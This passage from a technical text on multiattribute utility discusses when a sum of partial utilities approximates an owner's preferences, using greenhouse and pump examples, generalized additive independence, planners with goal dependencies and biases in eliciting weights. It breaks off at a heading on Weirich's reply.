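The sum differs from U by at most 0.1 for any outcome, a quarter of the interaction term. Its expected value for any gamble is therefore also off by at most 0.1, so an agent that chooses by the sum loses at most 0.2 in expected utility. The loss can reach 0.2 when the agent chooses between an even chance of achieving both goals or neither and an even chance of achieving only the first or only the second. The sum gives both gambles a value of 0.6, so the agent may pick the first, though their true expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.7.

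This sum is useless for choosing between the two gambles, even though its correlation with U is 0.987 across many random outcomes with both partial utilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. A designer who looked only at the correlation would wrongly conclude that the interaction hardly matters.

Yntema and Torgerson claimed that a sum is an excellent approximation whenever more of every parameter is always better. They supported this with an example that contained only pairwise products, in which the additive approximation accounted for 94% of the variance. Fischer tested the claim with up to nine parameters, generating 1,000 outcomes by drawing each parameter independently from 1 to 100. When the true function was a sum plus the products of all pairs, its correlation with an additive approximation was 0.964 for three parameters, 0.985 for six and 0.990 for nine. When the true function was a sum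 plus a single product of all the parameters, the correlation was 0.678 for six parameters and 0.480 for nine. Both functions meet Yntema and Torgerson's condition.

A weighted sum can approximate the pairwise products well here because all the parameters are positive and the interactions all have the same sign. When one parameter rises, every product that contains it rises too, and a larger weight on that parameter can account for most of the gain. A weighted sum is a worse approximation of a product of nine parameters, because the product depends much more on whether any one of them is low, and no choice of weights can represent that dependence.

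Replacing a curved term with a straight line can be just as serious a mistake. Fischer also took true functions that were sums of curved terms and replaced each curve with a straight line. For gently curved terms, the approximations had correlations of about 0.97 with the true functions. For terms that rose steeply and then levelled off, the correlations fell to between 0.70 and 0.73. Drawing each of these curves through three intermediate points raised them to about 0.97. An analyst with limited time may therefore do better to measure the partial utilities carefully than to look for small pairwise interactions.

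Stewart (1995), in *Simplified approaches for multicriteria decision making under uncertainty*, reached a similar conclusion by simulating risky choices. Replacing a full multiattribute utility function with a sum of its partial utilities changed the rankings very little, especially compared with the effect of imprecision in people's answers. Getting the partial utilities right mattered far more, and they had to reflect attitudes to gambles. A sum is therefore a reasonable starting point for problems like the simulated ones, but the simulations cannot show that the interactions between a particular owner's goals are small, or that a particular set of actions leaves correlations unchanged.

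Later simulations narrowed the claim. In *Using expected values to simplify decision making under uncertainty* (2009), Durbach and Stewart found that some simplified models are highly sensitive to extreme curvature in preferences. In *A comparison of simplified value function approaches* (2012), they stressed avoiding errors when applying such a model.

In another simulation, Stewart (1996) found that additive value functions recovered a decision maker's ideal ranking well even when the analyst had left out some criteria, confused others or received inconsistent answers. This held provided the faults were moderate and the analyst took care over how the worth of an extra unit changes from one level to another. But the ideal ranking was itself additive over the correct criteria, so the study does not show what happens when the true preferences contain products.

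The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for simple sums in 1979, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He reviewed studies in which people used several scores to predict a measurable outcome, such as graduate students' later grades. A weighted sum usually predicted better than expert judges, even if its weights were all equal, or random with the right signs. Dawes argued that experts know which scores matter and in which direction, but are poor at combining them.

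His argument is strong when there is an outcome to predict and each score tends to affect it in a consistent direction. It gives a designer good reason to prefer an explicit sum to an unaided overall impression. But a utility function has to represent what the owner wants, not predict an external outcome like a grade. A sum that matches the owner's preferences on most randomly chosen outcomes can still fail on the choices the agent faces.

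Those choices are often harder than randomly sampled ones, because the agent has already discarded the plans that are worse on every goal. Suppose the remaining plans have partial utilities that add up to 1. An equally weighted sum gives each of them 0.5. The owner with weights of 0.4 prefers an even split, worth 0.45, to either extreme, worth 0.4. The owner with weights of 0.7 prefers either extreme, worth 0.7, to the even split, worth 0.6. Among these plans, each owner's preference comes entirely from the interaction term.

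## Sums over overlapping groups of goals

A multilinear utility function has a constant for every group of parameters, but an owner may care about only a few interactions. A designer who knows which parameters interact can give each interacting group its own term and add up the terms. With three parameters, the result could be

U = f(x1, x2) + g(x2, x3).

Each term is a table with one entry for every combination of levels in its group, and a parameter can belong to more than one group. The tables can hold any numbers, so this form does not require utility independence. The two heating circuits in the earlier example are complements at low levels and substitutes at high ones. A single table for the pair can represent this, and the designer can still add separate terms for harvest and water.

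### Conditional additive independence

Suppose the greenhouse owner washes the tomatoes with water from the tank before selling them, so a harvest is worth more if there is water left. The owner also uses the water on winter seedlings in an uphill bed, which takes a charged battery to pump. A full tank is enough for both jobs, and washing needs no pump. The two tables could then be:

| | Full tank | Empty tank |
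|---|---|---|
| f: full harvest | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| f: no harvest | 0 | 0 |
| g: charged battery | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| g: flat battery | 0.1 | 0 |

Harvest and water are complements, and so are water and energy. But when the tank level is fixed, the owner does not care how harvest and energy vary together. With a full tank, a 50/50 gamble between having both a full harvest and a charged battery and having neither is worth 0.5·1.0 + 0.5·0.1 = 0.55. A 50/50 gamble between having only the full harvest and having only the charged battery is worth the same, 0.5·0.7 + 0.5·0.4 = 0.55. With an empty tank, both gambles are worth 0.15.

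Harvest and energy are *conditionally additively independent* given water if, when water is fixed at any level, the agent is indifferent between any two gambles with the same marginal probabilities for harvest and for energy. The definition also applies when harvest, energy and water are replaced by three groups of parameters, as long as the groups together include every parameter.

The form of the utility function follows from the earlier argument about matched and crossed gambles, applied separately at each tank level. Writing 0 for no harvest and for a flat battery, we get

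U(x1, x2, x3) = U(x1, x2, 0) + [U(0, x2, x3) − U(0, x2, 0)].

The first term depends only on harvest and water, and the bracket only on water and energy.

With ten levels per parameter, the two tables have 200 entries in total, compared with 1,000 for a table of every outcome and 30 for a plain sum. The reduction from the full table grows with the number of parameters. If ten parameters form a chain in which each shares a table with the next, nine tables with a total of 900 entries replace one table with ten billion.

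A planner also needs fewer probabilities to calculate expected utility. It needs to know how harvest varies with water and how water varies with energy, which takes 189 numbers instead of 999. Bacchus and Grove point out that the multiplicative form lacks this advantage. It has few constants, but its expected value can depend on how all the parameters vary together.

### Reading the terms off a graph

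A graph can show the independences, with a dot for each parameter and a line between any two parameters if the agent cares how they vary together when the rest are fixed. The greenhouse graph has lines from harvest to water and from water to energy, but none from harvest to energy. Every path from harvest to energy therefore passes through water, so water *separates* them.

Bacchus and Grove proved in 1995 that every utility function has a graph of this kind that represents its conditional additive independences exactly. If we divide the parameters into three groups, X, Y and Z, X and Y are conditionally additively independent given Z if and only if Z separates X from Y in the graph.

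They also proved that the utility function is a sum with one term for each maximal clique in the graph. A *clique* is a set of parameters that are all joined to one another, and it is *maximal* if no other parameter is joined to all of its members. In the greenhouse, the maximal cliques are {harvest, water} and {water, energy}, which give the terms f and g. With no lines, each parameter is a clique by itself, and U is a plain sum of single-parameter terms. With a line between every pair, U has one term containing every parameter, so the decomposition saves the designer no work.

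An analyst can draw the graph by considering two parameters at a time, which means 45 pairs for ten parameters. This works because of a lemma in Bacchus and Grove's proof. If U can be written as one sum with no term containing both harvest and energy, and as another with no term containing both harvest and temperature, then it can be written as a single sum that avoids both pairs. The analyst can therefore rule out pairs one by one without the results conflicting. A full check of each pair would cover every combination of levels of the other parameters, so in practice the analyst has to test a few combinations and judge the rest.

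### Sums the graph does not reveal

Now suppose that harvest and energy also interact, and that

U = f(x1, x2) + g(x2, x3) + h(x1, x3).

The graph is a triangle, and its only maximal clique contains all three parameters. Using one table per maximal clique would therefore require a single table with 1,000 entries, although three tables with 300 entries in total are enough.

Bacchus and Grove therefore also define *generalized additive independence*. Parameters have this property for a list of groups if the agent is indifferent between any two gambles that assign the same joint probabilities to the parameters within each group. The groups may overlap. The property holds exactly when U is a sum with one term per group, which is called the *generalized additive form*. Peter Fishburn had introduced this form in 1967 under the name "interdependent value additivity" (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012,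 *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*).

For the triangle, the condition rules out only interactions that involve all three parameters at once. We can test it with two gambles in which each parameter is either good or bad. The first gives equal chances of four outcomes: all three good, only the harvest good, only the water good, or only the energy good. The second also gives equal chances of four outcomes: all three bad, only the harvest bad, only the water bad, or only the energy bad. For any two parameters, both gambles give a probability of 1/4 to each combination of good and bad, so an owner whose utility is a sum over pairs must be indifferent between the gambles. An owner who gains something only if all three are good prefers the first gamble and therefore needs the full table.

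These results assume that the agent chooses between gambles. For rankings of outcomes that are certain, *Conditionally Additive Utility Representations* (Qin and Rommeswinkel, 2017) gives conditions for a value function of the form f(x1, x2) + g(x2, x3) when the parameters vary without gaps. At each fixed tank level, the ranking of harvests must not depend on energy, and the ranking of energy levels must not depend on the harvest. The ranking must also satisfy the generalized Reidemeister condition, which ensures that the steps in value at different tank levels are on the same scale.

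An example shows why the further condition is needed. Let V be x1 + x3 when the tank is empty and (x1 + x3)² when it is full. At either tank level, the sum x1 + x3 ranks the outcomes correctly. But full-tank totals of 1, 2 and 3 have the same value as empty-tank totals of 1, 4 and 9, so equal steps in one total match unequal steps in the other, and no value function of the required form can reproduce the whole ranking.

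Qin and Rommeswinkel extend the result to longer chains, such as a person's consumption over many periods when the value of today's consumption depends on yesterday's. They also cover the case where every term shares one parameter, such as a reference point against which a consumer judges all goods.

### Asking people for the terms

A designer can move only constants between the terms of a plain sum, but when groups of goals overlap, the designer can move any function of a parameter the groups share. For example, subtracting 0.5 from both full-tank entries of f and adding 0.5 to both full-tank entries of g leaves every outcome's utility unchanged. But f now gives a full harvest 0.1 with a full tank and 0.2 with an empty one, so someone who looked only at f would think the owner preferred the empty tank.

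Asking the owner for "the value of this harvest with this much water" therefore makes no sense unless the question also specifies the battery level. Even a question about a single parameter can be ambiguous. In *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, Gonzales and Perny (2005) give an example of a parameter with a worst, a middle and a best level. They ask what probability of getting the best level, and otherwise the worst, would be as good as getting the middle level for certain. The answer is 0.519, 0.467 or 0.505, depending on the level of another parameter in the same term.

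They avoid the ambiguity by asking only about complete outcomes. The analyst chooses a reference outcome, such as no harvest, an empty tank and a flat battery, and sets f to 0 whenever there is no harvest. This fixes how the value of water is divided between the terms. If the owner's answers give a utility of 0.7 to a full harvest with a full tank and a flat battery, and 0.1 to the same outcome without the harvest, then f is 0.6 for a full harvest with a full tank. Once f is complete, the analyst can find g in the same way. Most parameters stay the same within each question, which makes the outcomes easier to compare.

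With more groups, the analyst starts with one that shares parameters with only one other group and works through the rest in order. This requires the groups to form a tree. If four parameters form a ring, with a term for each neighbouring pair, Gonzales and Perny merge the four pairs into two groups of three. The larger groups require more questions, although the analyst can work out some answers from earlier ones. Gonzales and Perny consider it unreasonable in practice to ask people about terms with more than three parameters.

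Braziunas and Boutilier argue that people cannot compare complete outcomes with more than a few parameters. They prove that an analyst assessing one group can leave most of the parameters out, fixing only those that share a term with a member of the group, because the answer does not depend on the rest. In their example with seven parameters, a question about the fourth and fifth only has to fix the second and sixth. Putting all the tables on a common scale still takes questions about complete outcomes, but at most two per group.

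They tested the method on a simulated car-rental problem. Each car had 26 parameters, which allowed about 62 billion combinations, but a utility function built from 13 groups of at most five parameters needed only 378 numbers. They assumed the common scale was already known. The program then asked yes-or-no questions, each time choosing the one whose answer was expected to improve its recommendation most. Choosing a question took about a second. After 50 questions, the loss from recommending the wrong car had fallen by at least half. With randomly chosen questions, it fell by at most 20% even after 100. These results show that few questions may be enough, but the simulated customers always answered correctly, so the test does not show whether real customers could.

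### Finding the best outcome one parameter at a time

A program that has all the tables must still search for the best outcome. Suppose a diner chooses from ten starters, ten main courses, ten wines and ten desserts. Following an example by Gonzales and Perny, let the utility be

U = u1(starter, main course) + u2(main course, wine) + u3(dessert).

The program can find the best of the 10,000 possible meals in about 220 steps. For each main course, it finds the best starter and the best wine, and records their values. It then picks the main course with the highest total and chooses the dessert separately.

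The procedure, called *variable elimination*, removes one parameter at a time. To remove the starter, the program replaces u1 with a table that gives the value of the best starter for each main course. In general, the new table covers every parameter that shared a term with the one removed.

These tables can grow. Suppose the dessert also has to go with both the wine and the starter, so that the four parameters form a ring. The best main course now depends on the starter and the wine together. The program has to try ten main courses for each of the 100 combinations of starter and wine, and then ten desserts for each. With the final comparison of 100 totals, this takes about 2,100 steps.

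The order of removal also affects the size of the tables. If ten goods each share a term with one reference point, a program that removes the reference point first creates a table over all ten goods, with ten billion entries. If it removes the goods first, each new table has ten entries.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the largest group of parameters that the program has to consider together. If each parameter has ten levels, adding one to the group multiplies the work for that group by ten. The search can be hard even when the terms are small. In the triangle of harvest, water and energy, the three tables have only 300 entries in total, but removing any parameter means considering all three parameters at once, which takes 1,000 steps, as many as there are outcomes.

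In *GAI Networks for Decision Making under Certainty*, Gonzales and Perny use the graph to ask about preferences and to find the best outcome when there is no risk. In *GAI-Networks*, Gonzales, Perny and Queiroz also use it to rank outcomes and find compromises between several people.

### Planning with goals that depend on one another

In partial satisfaction planning, the planner decides which goals to achieve, and the terms can apply to sets of goals. Do and colleagues use the generalized additive form for this purpose. The designer gives a number f(S) to each set S of goals that needs one, and a plan earns that number if it achieves every goal in S:

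u(goals achieved) = Σ f(S) (over the sets S that the plan achieves in full).

For the two water pumps, f is 0.9 for each pump alone and −0.8 for the pair, so two working pumps are worth 1. Do's patent application *Method for solving model-based planning with goal utility dependencies* (2009) gives the example of a left and a right shoe, which are worthless separately, so f is positive only for the pair. The application also covers a printing system whose customers pay a price for a set of related jobs.

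The planner maximises net benefit, so it has to account for dependencies in both utility and cost. Do and colleagues built two planners. The first, iPUD, translates the problem into an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities over whole-number variables. For each set of goals, it adds a variable z that must be 1 if the plan achieves the whole set and 0 otherwise. If p1 and p2 are 1 for working pumps and 0 for broken ones, the constraints are

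z ≤ p1, z ≤ p2 and z ≥ p1 + p2 − 1.

The last constraint is needed because f is negative for the pair. Without it, the solver could choose a plan that repairs both pumps and still set z to 0 to avoid losing 0.8. iPUD finds the best plan up to a fixed length, but a longer plan may be better.

The other planner, SPUDS, builds plans step by step, estimating at each step how much more net benefit it can gain. To make the estimate, it first finds a low-cost relaxed plan, in which actions never undo anything, that achieves every reachable goal. It then works out which actions contribute to which goals and solves a small integer program to choose the most beneficial combination of goals and actions from the relaxed plan. The integer program can count an action shared by several goals once and include the utilities assigned to sets of goals.

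Benton reports tests on 80 problems from four standard domains: flying passengers between cities, taking pictures with satellites, exploring with rovers and buying goods at markets. The researchers generated the costs, utilities and dependencies at random within ranges chosen for each domain, and gave each planner ten minutes per problem. They also tested SapaPS, an earlier planner that ignored utility dependencies when estimating what it could gain.

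SapaPS did poorly in the passenger and market problems, where achieving a single goal often cost more than that goal was worth. Because it evaluated each goal separately, it was unlikely to select sets of goals that were worthwhile together. In the satellite problems, it could instead select too many goals because it did not account for the penalties for combining them.

iPUD did well on several rover problems, but it struggled to find good plans for large passenger and market problems. In the satellite problems, good plans often needed more steps than iPUD initially allowed. With the estimates described above, SPUDS found a better plan than all the other methods on 22 of the 80 problems, and a plan that was the best or within 0.1% of it on 45. Its estimates took between 3 and 200 times as long as those of SapaPS, but the better guidance was usually worth the extra time. Do and colleagues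 conclude that SPUDS scales much better than iPUD, although only iPUD guarantees the best plan up to a given length.

Benton later replaced the relaxed plan with one that ignores the order of actions but accounts for what they undo, so an aeroplane can no longer be in two cities at once. With a similar lookahead method, the planner found better plans in the same time on the domains tested.

### Turning lost utility into penalties

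Russell and Holden translate the same kind of problem into logic. Their program, MSATPLAN, uses *weighted partial Max-SAT*, in which a solver chooses whether each statement is true or false. The solver must satisfy all the hard conditions, which ensure that the plan is possible, and incurs a penalty for each soft condition it violates. The soft conditions represent the costs of actions and the utility the plan fails to gain.

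Penalties cannot be negative, so Russell and Holden measure each combination of goals against the best combination in its group. If we multiply the pump utilities by ten to get whole numbers, two working pumps are worth 10, one is worth 9 and none is worth 0. The penalties are then 0, 1 and 10. For instance, the condition "the first pump is broken or the second works" has a penalty of 1, and a plan violates it only if the first pump works and the second does not. A group of k goals may need 2^k such conditions, so the method suits small groups.

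They compared MSATPLAN with integer programming on problems from six planning domains. For each problem, they set length limits of one to ten steps and gave each program 30 minutes to find the best plan within each limit. They did not have the commercial solver that iPUD uses, so they rebuilt iPUD's method with an open-source one.

| Domain | Program that solved more cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|
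| Depot | MSATPLAN | 233% more |
| Truck | MSATPLAN | 107% more |
| ZenoTravel | Integer programming | 40% more |
| DriverLog | Integer programming | 27% more |
| Rovers | Integer programming | 2% more |

In the sixth domain, Pathways, a step that translates the problems for the integer program usually failed, so no comparison was possible. In the other domains, which method did better depended more on the domain than on any general advantage of one method, and a commercial solver might have changed the results. The utilities were again random, so the experiments compare the planners' speed but don't test how well the model fits anyone's preferences.

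The designer still has to supply the dependencies, which may differ between problems. Estlin and Gaines observe in *An Optimization Framework for Interdependent Planning Goals* that achieving the same combination of goals may raise a goal's utility in one problem and lower it in another.

### Learning the tables from choices

A program could also learn the tables from a person's past choices. If the groups are known, it can use linear programming to look for entries that fit those choices, as it can for a plain sum over discrete levels.

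*Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* considers sums over overlapping groups for recommending products, where a program may have to respond within a quarter of a second. A common alternative is a conditional preference network, which records the preferred levels of each parameter given the levels of certain others. These networks allow fast searches when preferences are simple, but networks without cycles cannot represent most complete rankings.

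Finding the groups is harder. *Preference Elicitation and Generalized Additive Utility* notes that the form is more flexible than a plain sum but makes finding out what a person prefers much more complex. Braziunas and Boutilier's procedure needs the groups in advance, and they call methods for finding the groups a priority for further research. A program cannot simply choose the groups that best fit past choices, because merging two groups never makes the fit worse but adds entries, many of which may not appear in any recorded choice.

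Even with the right groups, a designer can misread a learned table. Two programs can assign the same utility to every outcome and still have very different tables, because they divide the value of a shared parameter differently between tables. To find out what the person cares about, the designer has to compare the total utilities of complete outcomes.

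## Double counting and redefining the goals

A designer can keep the plain sum and redefine the goals, instead of keeping the original goals and summing over overlapping groups of them. Redefining the goals may correct a mistake if the original list counted one concern twice. It may also remove a value interaction if the owner really wanted something other than the parameters on the list.

### Harvest and revenue

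With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for harvest, water and energy, the greenhouse owner prefers 300 kilograms, 400 litres and 20 kilowatt-hours to 340 kilograms, 100 litres and 10 kilowatt-hours. The owner then adds revenue as a goal with a weight of 0.6, as in the earlier example of overlap. At a fixed price per kilogram, revenue has the same partial utility as the harvest.

| Term | 300 kg, 400 litres, 20 kWh | 340 kg, 100 litres, 10 kWh |
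|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Energy | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Total without revenue | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Revenue | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Total with revenue | 1.06 | 1.07 |

The agent now chooses the larger harvest and the nearly empty tank. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 divides both totals by 1.6, so the agent still makes the wrong choice.

The new function is still a sum over harvest, water and energy, but the weight on harvest is 1.2 instead of 0.6. The preferences it describes satisfy every independence condition but differ from the owner's. The designer can correct the mistake by removing revenue or by dividing the original 0.6 between harvest and revenue.

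A careful question about swings could have prevented the double counting. With revenue on the list, the weight of the harvest is the value of a full harvest that brings in no money. An owner who grows tomatoes only to sell them should say it is worth nothing. But such a harvest is impossible if all the fruit sells at a fixed price, so the owner may picture an ordinary harvest and give it the full 0.6. An owner who also likes giving tomatoes to neighbours has a reason to keep both goals, with a weight on the harvest that covers only the pleasure of giving.

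Correlation is a poor test of whether two goals overlap. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that a flat's location and cost may be strongly correlated, yet a tenant should count both. The book also distinguishes the value of an attribute from what it suggests about other attributes. Learning that your next flat has 200 square metres may be bad news, because large flats tend to be expensive or badly located. But the size still counts in the flat's favour when location and cost are held fixed.

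### Means and fundamental objectives

In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Keeney divides goals into *fundamental objectives*, which are the reasons a person cares about a decision, and *means objectives*, which matter because they help to achieve something else. To tell them apart, the analyst asks why each goal matters. If a goal matters because it helps to achieve another goal, it is a means objective, and the analyst asks the same question about that other goal. If it is simply one of the things the person cares about in this decision, it is fundamental.

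Suppose the greenhouse owner wants low humidity because damp air causes disease, disease destroys fruit, and less fruit means less revenue. The owner wants revenue for further reasons, such as a comfortable life, but the program affects these only through revenue, so the analyst can stop asking why at revenue. A sum with separate terms for humidity, disease, harvest and revenue would count the same loss of fruit up to four times.

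Water may also fail the test, because the owner wants it left in the tank for next season's crop, which makes it a means. It can stay on the list if the program plans only to the end of this season, because the water term stands in for a harvest that the program does not calculate. If the designer later extends the program's planning to next season and keeps the term, the sum will count that harvest twice.

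The partial utility of a means depends on a forecast. Four hundred litres of water are worth a lot before a dry winter and almost nothing before a wet one that will refill the tank anyway. The designer therefore has to revise the water term when the forecast changes, even though the owner still wants the same things.

Some goals are both means and ends. An owner may enjoy the sight of healthy plants and also want the fruit they produce. If the fruit is already a separate goal, the weight for healthy plants should cover only the enjoyment of seeing them.

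People find it hard to judge how much a means is worth. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) describes a 1987 experiment by Fischer and colleagues on pollution control, in which participants gave too much weight to emissions compared with illness. Weighing emissions correctly would have required estimating how much illness they cause. A designer who can predict the illness should use that prediction in place of the emissions.

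### Splitting a goal into parts

If an owner gives the harvest a weight of 0.4 and the analyst then lists the early and late crops separately, the weights of the two crops should add up to 0.4. In experiments, people often give the parts weights that do not add up to the weight of the whole.

In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives, described with three to six attributes in total. Objectives described in more detail received significantly higher weights. This *splitting bias* appeared with several weighting methods, but was somewhat weaker when the researchers derived the weights from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an attribute makes people notice it more. Marttunen and colleagues found five experiments on the effect,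 all of which reported it. It has appeared even among participants instructed to avoid it.

Dividing an objective into parts can raise the average weight people give it. In one experiment in Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), subjects gave an objective with four parts an average weight of about 0.5 when they weighted it as a whole, and 0.64 when they weighted the parts. Yet one of these subjects gave it almost the same weight both ways, 0.77 as a whole and 0.79 in parts. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, criticise earlier studies for drawing conclusions about individuals from averages like this. A rise in the average shows that some people gave the divided objective more weight, but not that most did.

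In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen looked at individuals and found that splitting an attribute can also lower its weight. They propose that the numbers people give mainly express the order of the attributes, and that dividing each number by the total then distorts the weights. Pöyhönen's comparison of weighting methods supports this. One method starts by giving 10 points to the least important attribute, and a person might then give four attributes 10, 20, 40 and 70. Another starts by giving 100 points to the most important attribute, and the same person might then give 70, 80, 90 and 100. The top attribute gets a weight of 0.50 by the first method and 0.29 by the second.

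Assigning weights by rank can raise or lower a goal's weight. For example, suppose an owner's true weights are 0.40 for the harvest, 0.32 for water and 0.28 for energy. The analyst splits the harvest into an early crop, worth 0.21, and a late crop, worth 0.19. The harvest ranks first as a single goal, but the two crops rank third and fourth.

| Points, from the highest rank down | Weight of the harvest as one goal | Combined weight of the two crops |
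|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, 80 (and 70 for a fourth goal) | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 40, 20, 10 (or 70, 40, 20, 10 for four goals) | 0.57 | 0.21 |

Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose a different mechanism, in which people start with equal weights and adjust them too little. A person with three goals starts the harvest at 1/3, but if the harvest is split into two crops, they start at 1/4 each, for a combined weight of 1/2.

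The same habit has the opposite effect when people first weight groups of goals and then divide each group's weight among its members. Marttunen and colleagues give an example with seven equally important goals, two in group A and five in group B, so group B should get 2.5 times the weight of group A. If someone gives both groups a weight of 0.5, each goal in A gets 0.25 and each goal in B only 0.10.

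To see whether this happens outside the laboratory, they collected 61 environmental and energy decisions with 230 sets of weights. Nearly all used the group-by-group procedure. In 71% of 103 sets from 23 decisions with groups of unequal size, goals in the smallest group had a higher average weight than goals in the largest group. This is consistent with the bias, but nobody knows the participants' true weights, and a small group may contain the goals that matter most. A stricter comparison used 20 sets in which the goal with the highest weight was outside the group with the highest weight. In 17 of them, that goal was in the smallest group.

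However, Marttunen and colleagues found no general tendency towards equal weights. The lowest weight among the main objectives averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43. People making real decisions distinguish between their goals, so Jacobi and Hobbs's model can be at most part of the explanation.

### Weights that ignore the range

As the larger greenhouse tank showed, a weight also has to change when the range of its parameter does. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, varied the ranges and found that people changed their weights less than the theory requires. The error was smaller when the researchers inferred the weights by regression than when they asked directly how many times more important one attribute was than another.

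Marttunen and colleagues cite a decision about wind farms in which the options differed by one point on a ten-point scale of public acceptance and by €117 million in investment costs. One stakeholder gave acceptance seven times the weight of cost. Taken literally, this makes one point of acceptance worth about €820 million. The stakeholder more likely meant that public acceptance matters more than money in general.

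Showing people the ranges helps, but even questions about explicit tradeoffs can still produce biased answers. *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory* (Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei, 2026) asked 336 participants to trade off three attributes of an apartment. Their weights depended on whether the questions compared the other attributes with the most important one or the least important one. Using both as reference points reduced the effect.

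### Changing parameters to remove an interaction

A designer with a correct list may still face a value interaction, and can try to remove it by measuring something else. Let x and y be the harvests of two beds, and let

U = x² + y² + xy.

The last term is an interaction. Now replace the two harvests by their total, s = x + y, and their difference, d = x − y. Then x² + y² = (s² + d²)/2 and xy = (s² − d²)/4, so

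U = 3s²/4 + d²/4.

The new function is a sum of a term for the total and a term for the difference.

This works for every quadratic utility function, with any number of parameters. In this example, completing the square gives another solution, U = (x + y/2)² + 3y²/4, whose parameters are x + y/2 and y. The two sums are equal for every outcome, so we cannot determine from the algebra which parameters are the owner's real goals.

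The change of parameters also turns the value interaction into a shared effect. An extra kilogram from the first bed used to change only x, and now it changes both s and d. A program that managed each parameter separately would go wrong with either pair of parameters. If each bed produces between 0 and 1 unit, the owner also cannot vary s and d freely, because the total can be 2 only if the difference is 0. Tests of whether utility is a sum then no longer apply directly if they assume that every combination of levels is possible.

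To see why quadratics are special, suppose that raising one new parameter moves the outcome in the direction (a, b), and raising the other moves it in the direction (c, e). The interaction between the new parameters is

ac·Uxx + (ae + bc)·Uxy + be·Uyy,

where Uxx, Uxy and Uyy are the second derivatives of U. In the example they are the constants 2, 1 and 2. The directions for s and d are proportional to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which give 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. For a quadratic function, directions that remove the interaction at one outcome remove it everywhere.

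With U = x²y, the second derivatives are 2y, 2x and 0, so the interaction is 2ac·y + 2(ae + bc)·x. It is zero at every outcome only if ac = 0 and ae + bc = 0. If a is zero, b is nonzero, so c must also be zero and both directions run along the y-axis. The same happens if c is zero. Two new parameters need two different directions, so no pair of weighted totals of x and y turns this utility function into a sum.

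Three parameters are enough, however:

x²y = [(x + y)³ − (x − y)³ − 2y³]/6.

Each term depends on just one of the parameters x + y, x − y and y. But any two of these determine the third, so the designer has removed the interaction by introducing overlap. A designer can rewrite any polynomial utility function as a sum like this by using enough overlapping parameters.

If the new parameters do not have to be weighted totals, one is enough. The designer can define p = x²y and write U = p. This works for any utility function because it treats the whole outcome as one parameter. But the designer has to know the utility of every outcome before calculating p, so the change doesn't explain why the owner prefers one outcome to another or reduce the number of questions the designer has to ask.

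A change of parameters is useful when people can measure the new parameters and judge their worth without already knowing the utility of every outcome. With the two water pumps, for example, the designer can replace "the first pump works" and "the second pump works" with "at least one pump works", worth 0.9, and "both pumps work", worth another 0.1. This gives the right total in every case. It also explains the numbers, since the owner mainly wants to be able to irrigate and slightly values having a spare.

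### Uncorrelated parameters can still interact

Statisticians have standard methods for replacing correlated measurements with uncorrelated ones. *Principal component analysis*, for example, finds weighted sums of the original measurements that do not correlate with one another. These sums describe how outcomes vary, not what the owner wants, so a designer cannot assume that they will serve as independent goals.

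Suppose the harvests x and y from the two beds are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. Their values still interact if U = x² + y² + xy. The total s = x + y and the difference d = x − y do not interact, but they are correlated, with a covariance of 4 − 1 = 3. Returning to x and y to make the parameters uncorrelated would bring back the interaction.

If the harvests x and y are uncorrelated, the expected value of xy is the average of x times the average of y. The agent can then calculate it from the two averages alone, but raising the average of x is still worth more when the average of y is high.

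Correlation also depends on the agent's plan. Wiring both pumps to one circuit makes their failures coincide, and installing the switch makes them alternate. The owner's preferences are the same in both cases, so a list of goals based on the correlations under one plan could be wrong for the other.

### Moore and Kagan against adding up

The pumps suggest that interactions disappear once the designer finds out what the owner ultimately wants. Philosophers disagree about whether this is always so.

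In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He called such wholes *organic unities*. Carlson (2016) retells an example by Roderick Chisholm. Looking at a painting may be better than listening to a piece of music, but for someone who also looks at a second, identical painting, the music may be the better addition. The ranking of painting and music depends on what else the person experiences, so preferential independence fails, even though nobody in the example wants either one as a means to something else.

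In the earlier example, health alone is worth 2, wealth alone is worth 1 and both together are worth 5. Moore would keep the parts at 2 and 1 and assign the remaining 2 to the whole. Others would say that wealth itself is worth 3 to a healthy person. Both descriptions give the same totals and the same choices by the agent, and in both, the amount that wealth adds depends on health.

Shelly Kagan made a related objection in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988), which is about whether acts are right or wrong. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. In James Rachels's famous pair, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, and another, with the same motive, watches his cousin drown. Both men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die does not matter in itself. Kagan replied that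 this conclusion follows only if a factor contributes the same amount in every case. If factors combine in another way, such as multiplication, one of them may make no difference in this pair and a large difference elsewhere.

A designer who compares only outcomes in which the first pump works could likewise conclude that the second pump hardly matters. Kagan's argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who generalises from a single comparison, though it does not prove that moral factors interact.

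### Weirich's reply

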